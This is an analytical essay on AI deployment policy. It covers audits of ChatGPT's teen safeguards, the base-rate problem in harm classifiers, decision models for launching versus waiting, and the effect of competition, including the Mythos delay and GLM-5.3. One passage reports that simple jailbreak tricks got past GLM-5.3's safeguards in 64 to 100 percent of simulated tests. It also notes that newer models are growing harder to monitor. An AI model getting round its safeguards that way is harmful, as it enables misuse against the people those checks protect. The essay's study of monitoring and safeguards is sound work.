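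These figures somewhat overstate how often ChatGPT failed to recognize a crisis. It urged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult in 94 percent of cases after the launch, up from 87 percent, so some replies without a hotline still showed that it had recognized the danger. But even a 95 percent referral rate may be too low for a product with so many users. If one in 1,000 of 100 million young users raised a crisis each week, a 5 percent miss rate would leave 5,000 of them a week without a referral.

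The psychiatrists judged that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one for 27 of them. A teenager who gets such a false alarm with every question about concentrating in class may stop reading the hotline number.

**Detection delay.** Testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parent accounts and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on them, for periods from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. Separate testing over weeks produced four alerts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch came within an hour, which is OpenAI's target.

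The alerts limited parents' power to act because they didn't give the time of the conversation. A parent who reads one at breakfast can't tell whether the child wrote the message ten minutes ago or the previous afternoon, so they don't know whether to check on the child immediately or wait until after school.

OpenAI disputes the finding about alerts. Accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and the company told ABC News that most of the testing may have ended before then (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). The institute replied that some accounts had been linked for longer, but did not publish how many. If 13 eligible accounts produced no alerts, the true alert rate could still be as high as 21 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If only five were eligible, it could be as high as 45 percent. OpenAI's objection therefore weakens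 the result considerably, but a system that alerts parents to most explicit disclosures would still be unlikely to miss five in a row.

OpenAI responds to the criticism of ChatGPT's crisis referrals with its own larger dataset, in which ChatGPT showed hotlines to users under 18 more often during the test period. But that number can also rise when ChatGPT shows more hotlines to people who don't need them. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would have to show what share of teenagers in crisis saw a hotline, and it has published no such figure.

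The tests also have weaknesses. The institute didn't calculate how well its graders agreed, ran every test from the San Francisco area, and can't separate the effect of the teen settings from other changes to the model between July and September. Common Sense Media also receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates, which could bias its ratings in either direction.

### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

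Suppose a product handles 10 million sessions a week, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones.

- Harmful sessions flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Harmless sessions flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000

The classifier raises about 100,000 flags, and 95 of them, or roughly one in 1,050, are right. Harmless sessions so outnumber harmful ones that a false alarm rate of 1 in 100 makes almost all the flags wrong. This is the *base-rate problem*. To make half the flags right, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 1 in 100,000.

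If a person needs two minutes to check a flag, the company needs about 83 full-time reviewers. Each reads about 1,200 flagged conversations a week, of which about one is a real case. A reviewer who has dismissed a thousand false alarms that week is likely to dismiss the real case too, so the whole system will probably miss more than the 5 percent of real cases that the classifier misses.

The harm to privacy may be greater still. Every week, strangers would read about 100,000 private conversations that contained nothing wrong. The people a self-harm classifier wrongly flags will mostly be grieving or ill, or writing about someone who was. They have more reason than most to want privacy, and some will stop asking for help if they learn that staff may read their conversations.

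How many false alarms a deployer can tolerate also depends on what happens after a flag. In Claude Fable 5, a flag only sends the request to a weaker model, so a mistake does the user little harm. OpenAI's new warnings about child abuse material are much harsher. They remove the conversation and lock the user out of ChatGPT for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). With the classifier in the example, this rule would lock out almost 100,000 innocent people a week.

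### How a second filter helps

The usual remedy is to run a slower, more careful check on only the flagged sessions. A larger model could read the whole conversation and the account's history. Running it on all 10 million sessions would cost too much, but running it on 100,000 would not. Suppose this second check also keeps 95 percent of the harmful sessions and 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Flags | Harmful sessions among them | Share of flags that are right |
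|---|---|---|---|
| After the classifier | About 100,000 | 95 | 0.1% |
| After the careful check | About 1,090 | 90 | 8% |

Staff now read about 1,090 conversations instead of 100,000, and one in twelve is actually harmful. One reviewer could read them all in a week. However, the careful check misses about five harmful conversations that the classifier had caught, which raises the miss rate of the whole system to nearly 10 percent.

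The example optimistically assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. The classifier has already flagged the harmless sessions that reach the careful check, such as the novelist's ransom scene, and a larger model may flag them for the same reasons. If the check wrongly flagged 10 percent of them instead of 1 percent, staff would face about 10,000 flags, fewer than 1 percent of them correct. A second filter therefore helps most when it uses different evidence from the first. For voice copying, it could look at whether the account is a day old and has made 40 short clips in 40 different voices.

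A better classifier can also cut false alarms. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI estimates that it flags 48 percent fewer uploaded images than the existing tool and finds about as many abusive ones, so each flag is about twice as likely to be right. Other companies that tried it got varied results. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72 percent of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, while at invideo AI a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. Those shares are far higher than the 0.1 percent in the example, probably because harmful images were more common in what these companies checked, and because fal counted only high-confidence flags. Neither share measures how many abusive images the classifier missed.

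### Finding out what the monitoring misses

Misses are hard to count because nobody has flagged them. In the example, five harmful sessions remain among 9.9 million unflagged ones, so reviewers would have to read about two million sessions to find one. A company can instead plant harmful cases it has written and count how many the system catches. By the rule of three, it needs about 60 planted cases with no misses to show that the miss rate is below 5 percent, and 15,000 to show that it is below 0.02 percent.

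Planted cases only resemble the attacks that testers can think of, so the company also needs reports from outside. If banks report 40 frauds with cloned voices and the classifier had flagged 30 of the clips, the miss rate is probably around 25 percent. This estimate is possible only after launch, and it covers only frauds that victims notice.

Monitoring can also work well on average and still fail to protect one group. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenAI's classifier caught 61.3 percent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups reported. It missed images of Black children 2.5 to 4 times as often. They praise OpenAI for publishing the figures, because developers of competing classifiers don't, so nobody can tell whether those classifiers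 are better or worse. Organizations that use the classifier can use such figures to choose a cutoff and decide which images a person should check. A release condition should set a maximum miss rate for each large group of users or likely victims. The audiobook company, for example, could require separate results for every language it sells the feature in.

Passing these tests once isn't enough, because the model keeps changing. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT named a hotline in 63 percent of its replies to prompts about depression before the teen version launched, and in 3 percent afterward. OpenAI had meant the update to make teenagers safer, and only repeating the same prompts revealed the drop. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reported that newer models are becoming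 harder to monitor, so a company that has met its release condition may need to test it again. The simplest rule is to rerun the planted cases whenever the company changes the model, the classifier or the cutoff, and to hold back the change if the results no longer meet the condition.

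## When is waiting worth more than launching?

Waiting is worth more to the public when an unmonitored launch would, on average, do more harm than good. It can also be worth more when a launch looks slightly beneficial, if the company can't undo the launch and will soon know more. In both cases, someone has to estimate how likely serious harm is.

### A small decision model

Suppose the audiobook company will have its monitoring ready in T weeks. Until then, it can't tell whether voice copying does a lot of harm or only a little. Let b be the weekly benefit to the public, H the weekly harm if harm is high, L the weekly harm if it is low, and p the probability that it is high. The benefit lies between L and H, so the company would keep a low-harm feature and withdraw a high-harm one if it could tell them apart.

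Once the monitoring is ready, the company can tell, and from then on it does the same thing whether or not it launched early. Only the first T weeks differ. Waiting gives the public nothing in those weeks, and launching gives it, on average,

T × [b − pH − (1 − p)L]

Waiting is therefore better if

pH + (1 − p)L > b

Suppose launching brings a benefit of b = 10 a week and causes harm of either L = 1 or H = 200 a week, in units of $100,000. If the probability of the higher harm, p, is 5 percent, the expected harm is 0.05 × 200 + 0.95 × 1 = 10.95 a week, which is more than the benefit, so the company should wait. If p is 4 percent, the expected harm is 8 + 0.96 = 8.96, and the company should launch. The benefit equals the expected harm when p = (b − L)/(H − L) = 9/199, or about 4.5 percent. The length of the wait, T, doesn't affect the decision, because it only multiplies the gain or loss from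 waiting.

The company may still do better by launching. If it collected the whole benefit but paid for only half the harm, its expected cost at 5 percent would be about 5.5 a week, and it would launch. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models the same problem for whole industries, where companies that don't bear all the damage adopt a technology at the wrong pace for society.

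### How much depends on a guess

Nobody can estimate p precisely enough to tell 4 percent from 5. The company will launch voice copying once, so it can't count how many launches in a hundred go badly. Two careful employees could study the same evidence, settle on 4 and 5 percent, and recommend opposite decisions. The other numbers are guesses too. If H is 180 instead of 200, the expected harm at 5 percent falls to 9.95, and the company should launch after all.

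Near the switching point, though, the wrong choice loses little on average. Launching at 5 percent loses about $95,000 a week, and waiting at 4 percent forgoes about $104,000. With larger errors, setting p too low can lose much more than setting it too high. If the company waits when it should have put p at 1 percent, the public loses 7 units a week, but if it launches when it should have put p at 20 percent, the public loses 31. This is a reason to use the average of several estimates instead of the most common one. If nine equally credible experts say 2 percent and the tenth says 40 percent, nearly all of them favor launching, but their average is 5.8 percent, so the company should wait.

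Waiting is expensive even when it is the right choice. If the chance that the feature is the high-harm kind is 5 percent, there is a 95 percent chance that it is the low-harm kind, which is worth $900,000 a week. Each week without monitoring therefore costs the public 0.95 × $900,000 = $855,000 on average, so the public would gain from quite a large effort to finish the monitoring sooner.

### When the company can't undo a launch

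The calculation so far assumes that the harm stops when the company withdraws the feature. If the company published the voice model's weights instead, people would keep using the model after the company learned that it was harmful.

At p = 4 percent, launching ten weeks early looks worth 10 × 1.04 = 10.4. But if the harm turns out to be high, the public loses 190 in every later week of use, a loss the company could have prevented by waiting. At a 4 percent chance, that averages 7.6 per week, so two more weeks of use lose 15.2, more than the gain from launching early. If use continues for a year, the switching point falls from 4.5 percent to about 0.8 percent.

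That 7.6 a week is the value of still being able to decide against launching. Economists call it *quasi-option value*, or often just option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more.

The idea comes from two papers on land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness whose future value is unknown. A developer can build next year on land that is still wild, but can't restore the wilderness after building. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will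 take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk. The audiobook company would make this mistake if it published the weights because 8.96 is less than 10. Economists later found a similar reason for businesses to delay investments, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the two ideas are related.

Option value doesn't always favor delay. The 1974 results cover simple cases, such as an all-or-nothing choice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* extends them to many other cases, but finds an exception when people are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later. Waiting can be irreversible too. Someone losing their speech to an illness may no longer be able to record a sample by the time the company is ready to copy their voice.

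### When only use gives the information

If only real use can reveal a harm, a company learns nothing about it by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, studies this case with a two-period model. A planner decides how widely people may use AI in the first period. If the AI is harmful, wider use makes the planner more likely to find out before the second period. An early launch can then be worthwhile even at an expected loss, because it improves the later decision.

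If a second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first, the audiobook company's switching point rises from 4.5 percent to about 8.3 percent, so at p = 5 percent it should now launch. (Two formulas in Gans's manuscript contain slips, so these figures are calculated from his payoff equations.) What the company learns by launching is worth more the longer people would use a safe product. If the second period were ten times as long as the first and counted in full, launching would be better for p up to about 34 percent.

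In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Under that assumption, adoption should start slowly and speed up. Surprisingly, they also find that if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because the potential damage grows along with the benefits.

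Gans compares each kind of learning with having no way to learn. In the table, an optimist is someone who would launch without further information. For the audiobook company, that is anyone who puts p below 4.5 percent.

| Source of information | The company can undo the launch | The company can't undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Launch sooner | Optimists hold back; pessimists may launch sooner |
| Time or laboratory work | No change | Optimists hold back; no change for pessimists |

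The case for launching to learn is weaker when the company is waiting for monitoring. In Gans's model, a full launch always reveals the damage, but the audiobook company is waiting because it can't see the damage. It would learn from a launch only if someone else, such as a bank, noticed the harm. If use had only a 50 percent chance of exposing high harm, the switching point would fall from 8.3 percent to 5.8 percent, and if use exposed nothing, it would return to 4.5 percent. Launching to learn is therefore more reasonable for fraud, which victims often discover, than for emotional dependence, which they may not recognize.

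A partial launch makes the decision less sensitive to the guess for p. If the company can't undo a launch, and launching to half its customers halves the chance of exposing the harm, Gans's model has it start with 58 percent of customers when p is 4 percent and 44 percent when p is 5 percent. Raising the guess by one point shrinks the launch by about a quarter instead of canceling it. If the company can undo the launch, the best choice in the model is still to launch to everybody or nobody.

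In practice, companies learn from both use and time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a regulator who doesn't know how much a company is learning or how much it cares about harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from a speed limit, a cap on how far the company may expand in each period. The cap rises as evidence of safety accumulates. Among the policies that protect equally well against both unknowns, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. A company that expands more slowly than the cap allows keeps the option of stopping. But in their model nobody can ever scale the technology back, which is too pessimistic for a feature that runs on the company's own servers.

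### Monitoring that may never arrive

If the company can't be sure its monitoring will ever work, the length of the wait starts to matter. Suppose p is 5 percent, the company can withdraw the feature, and high harm would become apparent through use within ten weeks, even without monitoring. Over a year, the choices compare as follows.

| Choice | Expected value to the public over 52 weeks |
|---|---|
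| Launch now | 349.6 |
| Wait, and monitoring is certain at week 10 | 359.1 |
| Wait all year, with a 10% chance that monitoring never works | 323.2 |
| Same chance, but launch at week 10 regardless | 349.6 |

Launching now loses 0.95 a week for ten weeks, then gains 8.55 a week for 42. Waiting avoids the early loss of 9.5, a small advantage over a whole year. If the company is willing to wait all year, waiting is worse than launching when the chance of failure is above about 3 percent. If it sets a ten-week deadline, it can accept a chance of up to 10 percent. A deferral with no deadline, like OpenAI's for ChatGPT's adult mode, is therefore harder to justify than one with a set date for reconsidering it.

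The deadline helps only because use would expose the harm. If use wouldn't expose it, an unmonitored launch at 5 percent loses 0.95 every week, however long the company has waited. The company should not launch until its monitoring works or its estimate of p falls.

### Benefits to defenders

The benefit b includes harm that the capability helps other people prevent. At p = 5 percent, one more unit of this benefit raises b to 11, above the expected harm of 10.95. This matters most in computer security. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, argues in *Our principles* that as models get better at hacking, people must rapidly use them to secure critical infrastructure and open-source software. Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, describes a wave of AI-found software flaws that some call "Black October", and an urgent effort to use the same ability for defense before criminals exploit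 it. Ball works at OpenAI but presents the essay as his own view.

This argument supports giving defenders access more clearly than it supports a general launch. Suppose defenders would provide 30 percent of the total benefit and cause 5 percent of the expected harm. At p = 5 percent, giving access only to them is worth 3 − 0.55 = 2.45 a week, while waiting is worth 0 and a general launch loses 0.95. Waiting is also worth less if rivals launch anyway, because it then prevents less of the harm.

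### The precautionary principle

*The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article in The Namibian, summarizes the precautionary principle as a call to slow down and learn more when an activity could do irreparable harm. It applies the principle to a March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training their strongest systems for at least six months. The best-known version of the principle, in the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

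People who hold this view mainly dispute how the decision treats p and H. They want the company to show that p is small, instead of leaving critics to prove that it is large. If H is big enough, even a tiny p justifies waiting. With H at one million and the other numbers unchanged, the company should wait whenever p is above about 1 in 110,000.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, applies this reasoning to the largest possible harm. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) has a decent chance of causing human extinction, people should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. If the chance really is decent, the case for waiting is very strong, because no later benefit could make up for extinction and nobody could learn from the mistake.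 The same case doesn't apply to a voice feature, where H is large but finite and the company can switch the feature off.

The usual objection to waiting is that it can also do irreparable harm. When clozapine disappeared from most markets, patients lost a drug that worked where others had failed. The Rio version can account for this because it calls only for cost-effective measures, and a measure that does more harm than good isn't cost-effective. A stricter version that counts only H can't, and it would make large decisions depend on probabilities too small for anyone to estimate.

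### Permissionless innovation

In *Permissionless Innovation*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should, by default, be free to try new technologies without first getting officials' approval. He expects fewer services, higher prices and slower growth if precaution prevails. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he says that a strict precautionary principle would have banned planes, trains and cars, which were all risky at first and became safer only through trial and error.

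Thierer mainly disputes that anyone can know p and H in advance. In *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* (City Journal, September 2026), he borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's phrase "the pretence of knowledge" to criticize experts who think they understand society well enough to direct it. He would probably also say that companies and regulators underestimate b, since nobody can predict everything people will do with a new tool. The gap between 4 and 5 percent supports him here, because no official could defend a ban based on so small a difference.

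But the company faces the same uncertainty as the official and still has to decide whether to launch. Thierer objects to governments requiring permission, and a company that holds back its own product is using the freedom he defends. Trial and error also depends on people noticing the errors. Everyone could see when an early plane crashed, and engineers could examine the wreck, but a family that loses money to a cloned voice may never find out which company's product was used.

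In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, an engineer who blogs as prof serious (2026) shares Thierer's dislike of rules against speculative harms, but wants society to invest in the technical ability to observe what happens, detect harm and intervene quickly. This amounts to making T as short as possible. Someone who favors precaution could support that investment without giving up anything.

### Iterative deployment

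OpenAI's policy of *iterative deployment* is to release gradually stronger systems and learn from each. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, would be better than a sudden one because it would give people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and make rules while the stakes were fairly low.

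OpenAI makes its fullest case for launching in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025). The post argues that if AGI arrived in one sudden leap, companies could only practice for it by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. If progress is continuous, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If a model's risks were unacceptable, OpenAI says it might restrict access to trusted users or release what the AI has made instead of the AI itself.

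This position conflicts with two assumptions of the decision model, that waiting brings the information and that H stays fixed. Once people have heard imperfect voice copies, banks may stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and families may agree on a code word. If such changes reduced H from 200 to 150, the expected harm at p = 5 percent would fall to 8.45, and the company should launch. However, this adaptation comes at the expense of people who lose money before the banks change. Warnings and news reports can bring about some of the same changes without a launch.

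The argument also depends on the next system resembling the current one. Experience with a voice that listeners can recognize as artificial is little help in predicting the harm from one that fools close relatives. The technology can improve gradually while the harm rises suddenly when people can no longer hear the difference.

According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the burden of proof in the 2025 post favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In the example, the company should wait even when the chance of high harm is only 5 percent, and evidence of a 5 percent chance is far from incontrovertible evidence of danger.

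Altman cites GPT-2 as a lesson in favor of release, calling the worry about publishing it "misplaced" in retrospect. The lack of a disaster is weak evidence that the worry was misplaced. Suppose a 5 percent chance of serious harm is enough to justify waiting. The capability will still turn out to do little harm 19 times out of 20, and the wait will then look unnecessary. Altman's essay also favors caution under uncertainty, with limits loosened as evidence accumulates.

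By November 30, 2026, OpenAI wanted more than that for the most powerful systems. Its *People must remain in control of the future* calls for continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company wants AI laboratories to agree on such limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Like the precautionary principle, this puts the burden of proof on the developer. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That may be too harsh, but nobody can use a rule that requires "sufficient safeguards" to settle a decision until somebody specifies how small p has to be.

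## Does competition defeat holding back?

Competition makes holding back less useful to the public and more expensive for the deployer, but it makes holding back pointless only in some cases. People who object that "somebody else will launch it anyway" may mean that holding back does no good, or that it costs the deployer too much. Holding back can do some good even when it costs the deployer too much.

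### Will a rival supply the capability anyway?

In the earlier audiobook company example, voice copying has a weekly benefit of b = 10 (in units of $100,000) and a 20 percent chance of high harm. The expected harm is then D = 40.8 a week. With no rival, waiting is worth D − b = 30.8 a week.

Now a rival sells voice copying too. If the company waits, the rival replaces a share r of the use, so the public still gets rb of the benefit and suffers rD of the harm. The gain from waiting becomes

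(1 − r)(D − b)

If the rival replaces 80 percent of the use, the gain falls from 30.8 to about 6.2. It stays positive because the lost benefit and the prevented harm shrink by the same factor. If waiting was right without a rival, it is still right with one, though it matters less. The public has nothing to gain from waiting only if the rival replaces all of the use (r = 1).

The balance can change if the rival's product is more or less dangerous. If each use of it does k times as much harm, waiting is worth

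D(1 − rk) − b(1 − r)

| Share of use the rival replaces | Rival half as harmful | Equally harmful | Twice as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| 30% | 27.7 | 21.6 | 9.3 |
| 80% | 22.5 | 6.2 | −26.5 |
| 100% | 20.4 | 0 | −40.8 |

A careful company can therefore do harm by waiting while a careless one takes its customers. But the −26.5 figure depends on the careful company drawing fraudsters away from the careless one by launching, and fraudsters have little reason to move to a product with better safeguards. The careful company would mostly attract honest customers, and the fraud would continue elsewhere.

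The case for waiting can also be weaker if fraudsters are willing to switch to a rival product. Suppose the rival is equally harmful and would replace 90 percent of the fraud during the wait, but only 40 percent of the honest use. Waiting then prevents 4.1 units of harm a week but gives up 6 units of benefit, so the company should launch. A single r works better for harms such as emotional dependence, which depend on how much ordinary people use the product.

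The value of r can vary greatly between users, as it does for erotic chatbots. xAI's Grok had a companion character with a sexual mode from July 2025, three months before OpenAI promised an adult mode for ChatGPT. For an adult determined to find an erotic chatbot, r was close to 1, and OpenAI's delay made little difference. The delay gave much more protection to a 14-year-old who used ChatGPT for homework and wouldn't have looked for another app.

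The share of the withheld capability that rivals replace also changes over time. A rival that needs six months to catch up replaces none of it until then, and even a short delay can help if people use it to repair what the capability would be used to attack.

### The deployer's own loss

The company's commercial loss doesn't shrink by the factor 1 − r. Suppose it would earn $300,000 a week from voice copying. A ten-week wait costs it $3 million in sales. If the rival's new customers then stay with the rival, and this cuts the company's voice-copying revenue by a fifth for the next year, it loses another $3.1 million. Without a rival, some of those customers would have bought from the company later.

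If the chance of high harm is 5 percent instead of 20, and an equally harmful rival replaces 80 percent of the use, the same wait is worth only $190,000 to the public, and the company would give up $6.1 million by waiting. Much of that money would go to the rival, so it wouldn't be lost to society, but the company's shareholders would still bear the loss.

Competition is a stronger objection than the claim that waiting is useless, because it explains why a company might launch even when it agrees that the public would be better off if it waited. OpenAI's experience with adult mode suggests that a company can sometimes bear the losses from waiting, since ChatGPT kept more than a billion weekly users without the feature, but a company that delays its main product risks losing much more.

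### Why racing teams cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this pressure as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

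A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster to the team, and if e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ in skill. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. That is worth almost s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as

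s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses full safety if its lead, Δ, is at least as large as the enmity between the teams, e, and a safety level of s = Δ/e otherwise. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. If the teams are tied, neither takes any precautions.

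More teams make disaster more likely. If each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, enmity is at its maximum, and no team knows any team's skill, including its own, then two teams will each choose a safety level of 1/2 and five teams will each choose 1/5. The chance of disaster therefore rises from 50 to 80 percent.

The danger also increases when the teams know more about the race. If the two teams know both skill levels, the leader's safety depends on its actual lead, which averages only 1/3, and the average chance of disaster is 67 percent instead of 50. Public tests that rank AI companies' models could have this effect, though they also help governments identify which models to worry about.

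The model fits a race to superintelligence better than the sale of a voice feature, because it has one prize and the loser can't sell anything afterward. Real companies can launch second and still make money, which leaves more room for caution. But the model also assumes that a disaster hurts the team that causes it. The audiobook company loses little when a customer uses its voice feature to defraud someone, so it may have less reason for caution than the teams in the model.

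### What the Mythos delay cost Anthropic

In the model, a company can give up some of its lead for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay of the Mythos models in similar terms in October 2026. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

He seems to be right about the size of the lead. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits (working attacks on software flaws). Rivals closed the gap quickly. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in two of ten attempts, against three of ten for Mythos Preview. No earlier model had completed it, and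 a difference of one success could easily be chance. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that by late June, a version of OpenAI's model built for security work was beating Mythos 5 on key tests.

It is less clear how much money the delay cost. Amodei gave no figure, and he was defending his company's record, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity, so it would have lost some of those sales anyway.

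Anthropic's wait was still useful despite OpenAI's progress, because OpenAI also restricted its own hacking model. A competitor offsets the benefit of holding back only if it gives dangerous users access.

### GLM-5.3 and the months gained

The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, developed a rival model with much weaker limits. On August 14 it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). It then released the weights under an open license. Z.ai had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but critics told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that such protections are harder to enforce after people have downloaded a model.

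*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview can. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was judging a competitor, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.3 and called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

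GLM-5.3 came out after Anthropic had ended its wait, so it couldn't have made that wait pointless. The best open model around Fable 5's launch in June was probably Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2. CAISI found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker Anthropic model released about four months before. Other open models were further behind. When US and British government institutes tested one called Kimi K3 in July, it didn't run code of its choosing on the target in any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with safeguards off, did so in 20 on average, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If Anthropic had still been withholding Mythos in September, the case for waiting would have been much weaker.

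Fasano and colleagues credit the trusted organizations in Project Glasswing with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. But in November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck had counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. The ledger may leave out some of the partners' work, and maintainers don't always announce repairs. Still, the delay seems to have helped defenders find flaws more than fix them.

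A longer wait or wider access might have led to more repairs. Z.ai presented its launch as a challenge to restricted models like Mythos, arguing that small security teams and free software developers should have advanced tools too. This argument has some force when there are too few people to make repairs. But by publishing the weights, Z.ai also gave the tools to attackers.

### Does leading raise standards or speed up the race?

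Amodei made his remark about the lost lead in reply to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI. After a leaked AI safety bill from Anthropic caused a backlash, Calvin wrote on October 19 that the company's response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the matter. Two days later Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer, including the Mythos delay, strict biology safeguards that rivals use as a selling point against Anthropic, and work on California's AI safety law, SB 53. He also conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better.

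A list of expensive product decisions doesn't really address a complaint about legislation. But the Mythos entry is relevant to whether competition defeats holding back, because Amodei's defense is that a company can change what its competitors do.

Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a responsible practice to attract staff and customers. In October he said the strategy works only for a company at the frontier. In November he added that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't the leader, but less powerfully. He admitted a "real tension", because being ahead also accelerates the field.

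The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence in order to lead on safety, which encourages others to join both races. He believes Anthropic's best safety practices are still woefully inadequate, and argues that other companies copying them doesn't make up for the extra speed. He also takes Amodei's admission to mean that Anthropic could set an example from second place.

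In the race model, a company without a lead has no spare time to work on safety, which supports Amodei. But adding a strong competitor narrows everyone else's lead, which supports Mowshowitz. For Anthropic's participation to make the race safer, it would have to raise other companies' standards by more than its presence lowers them.

Events in 2026 don't settle whether competition defeats holding back. OpenAI restricted its hacking model within weeks of mocking Anthropic's limits, and even Z.ai delayed releasing its weights for two weeks. Both look like small successes for the race to the top, though each company also had its own reasons to fear an embarrassing attack. But Z.ai also measured itself against Mythos, then published a nearly equal model that almost anyone could misuse. Nobody can tell how much later Z.ai would have released GLM-5.3 if Anthropic had stayed behind.

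### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI has written down what it might do when a competitor is less careful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules on dangerous capabilities, covers the case in which another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and without comparable safeguards. Such a release raises the risk to the world and limits how much OpenAI can reduce it by being careful. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in that area, but only if

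- it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- it publicly acknowledges the change, and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to prove it.

The reasoning resembles the calculation with r, since OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing help that criminals can already get from a rival. The clause drew criticism when it appeared in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025), but it is stricter than a promise simply to match competitors. Public acknowledgment is probably its best feature, because it lets outsiders see the change and argue about it. A company with no such rule might quietly loosen its safeguards under pressure.

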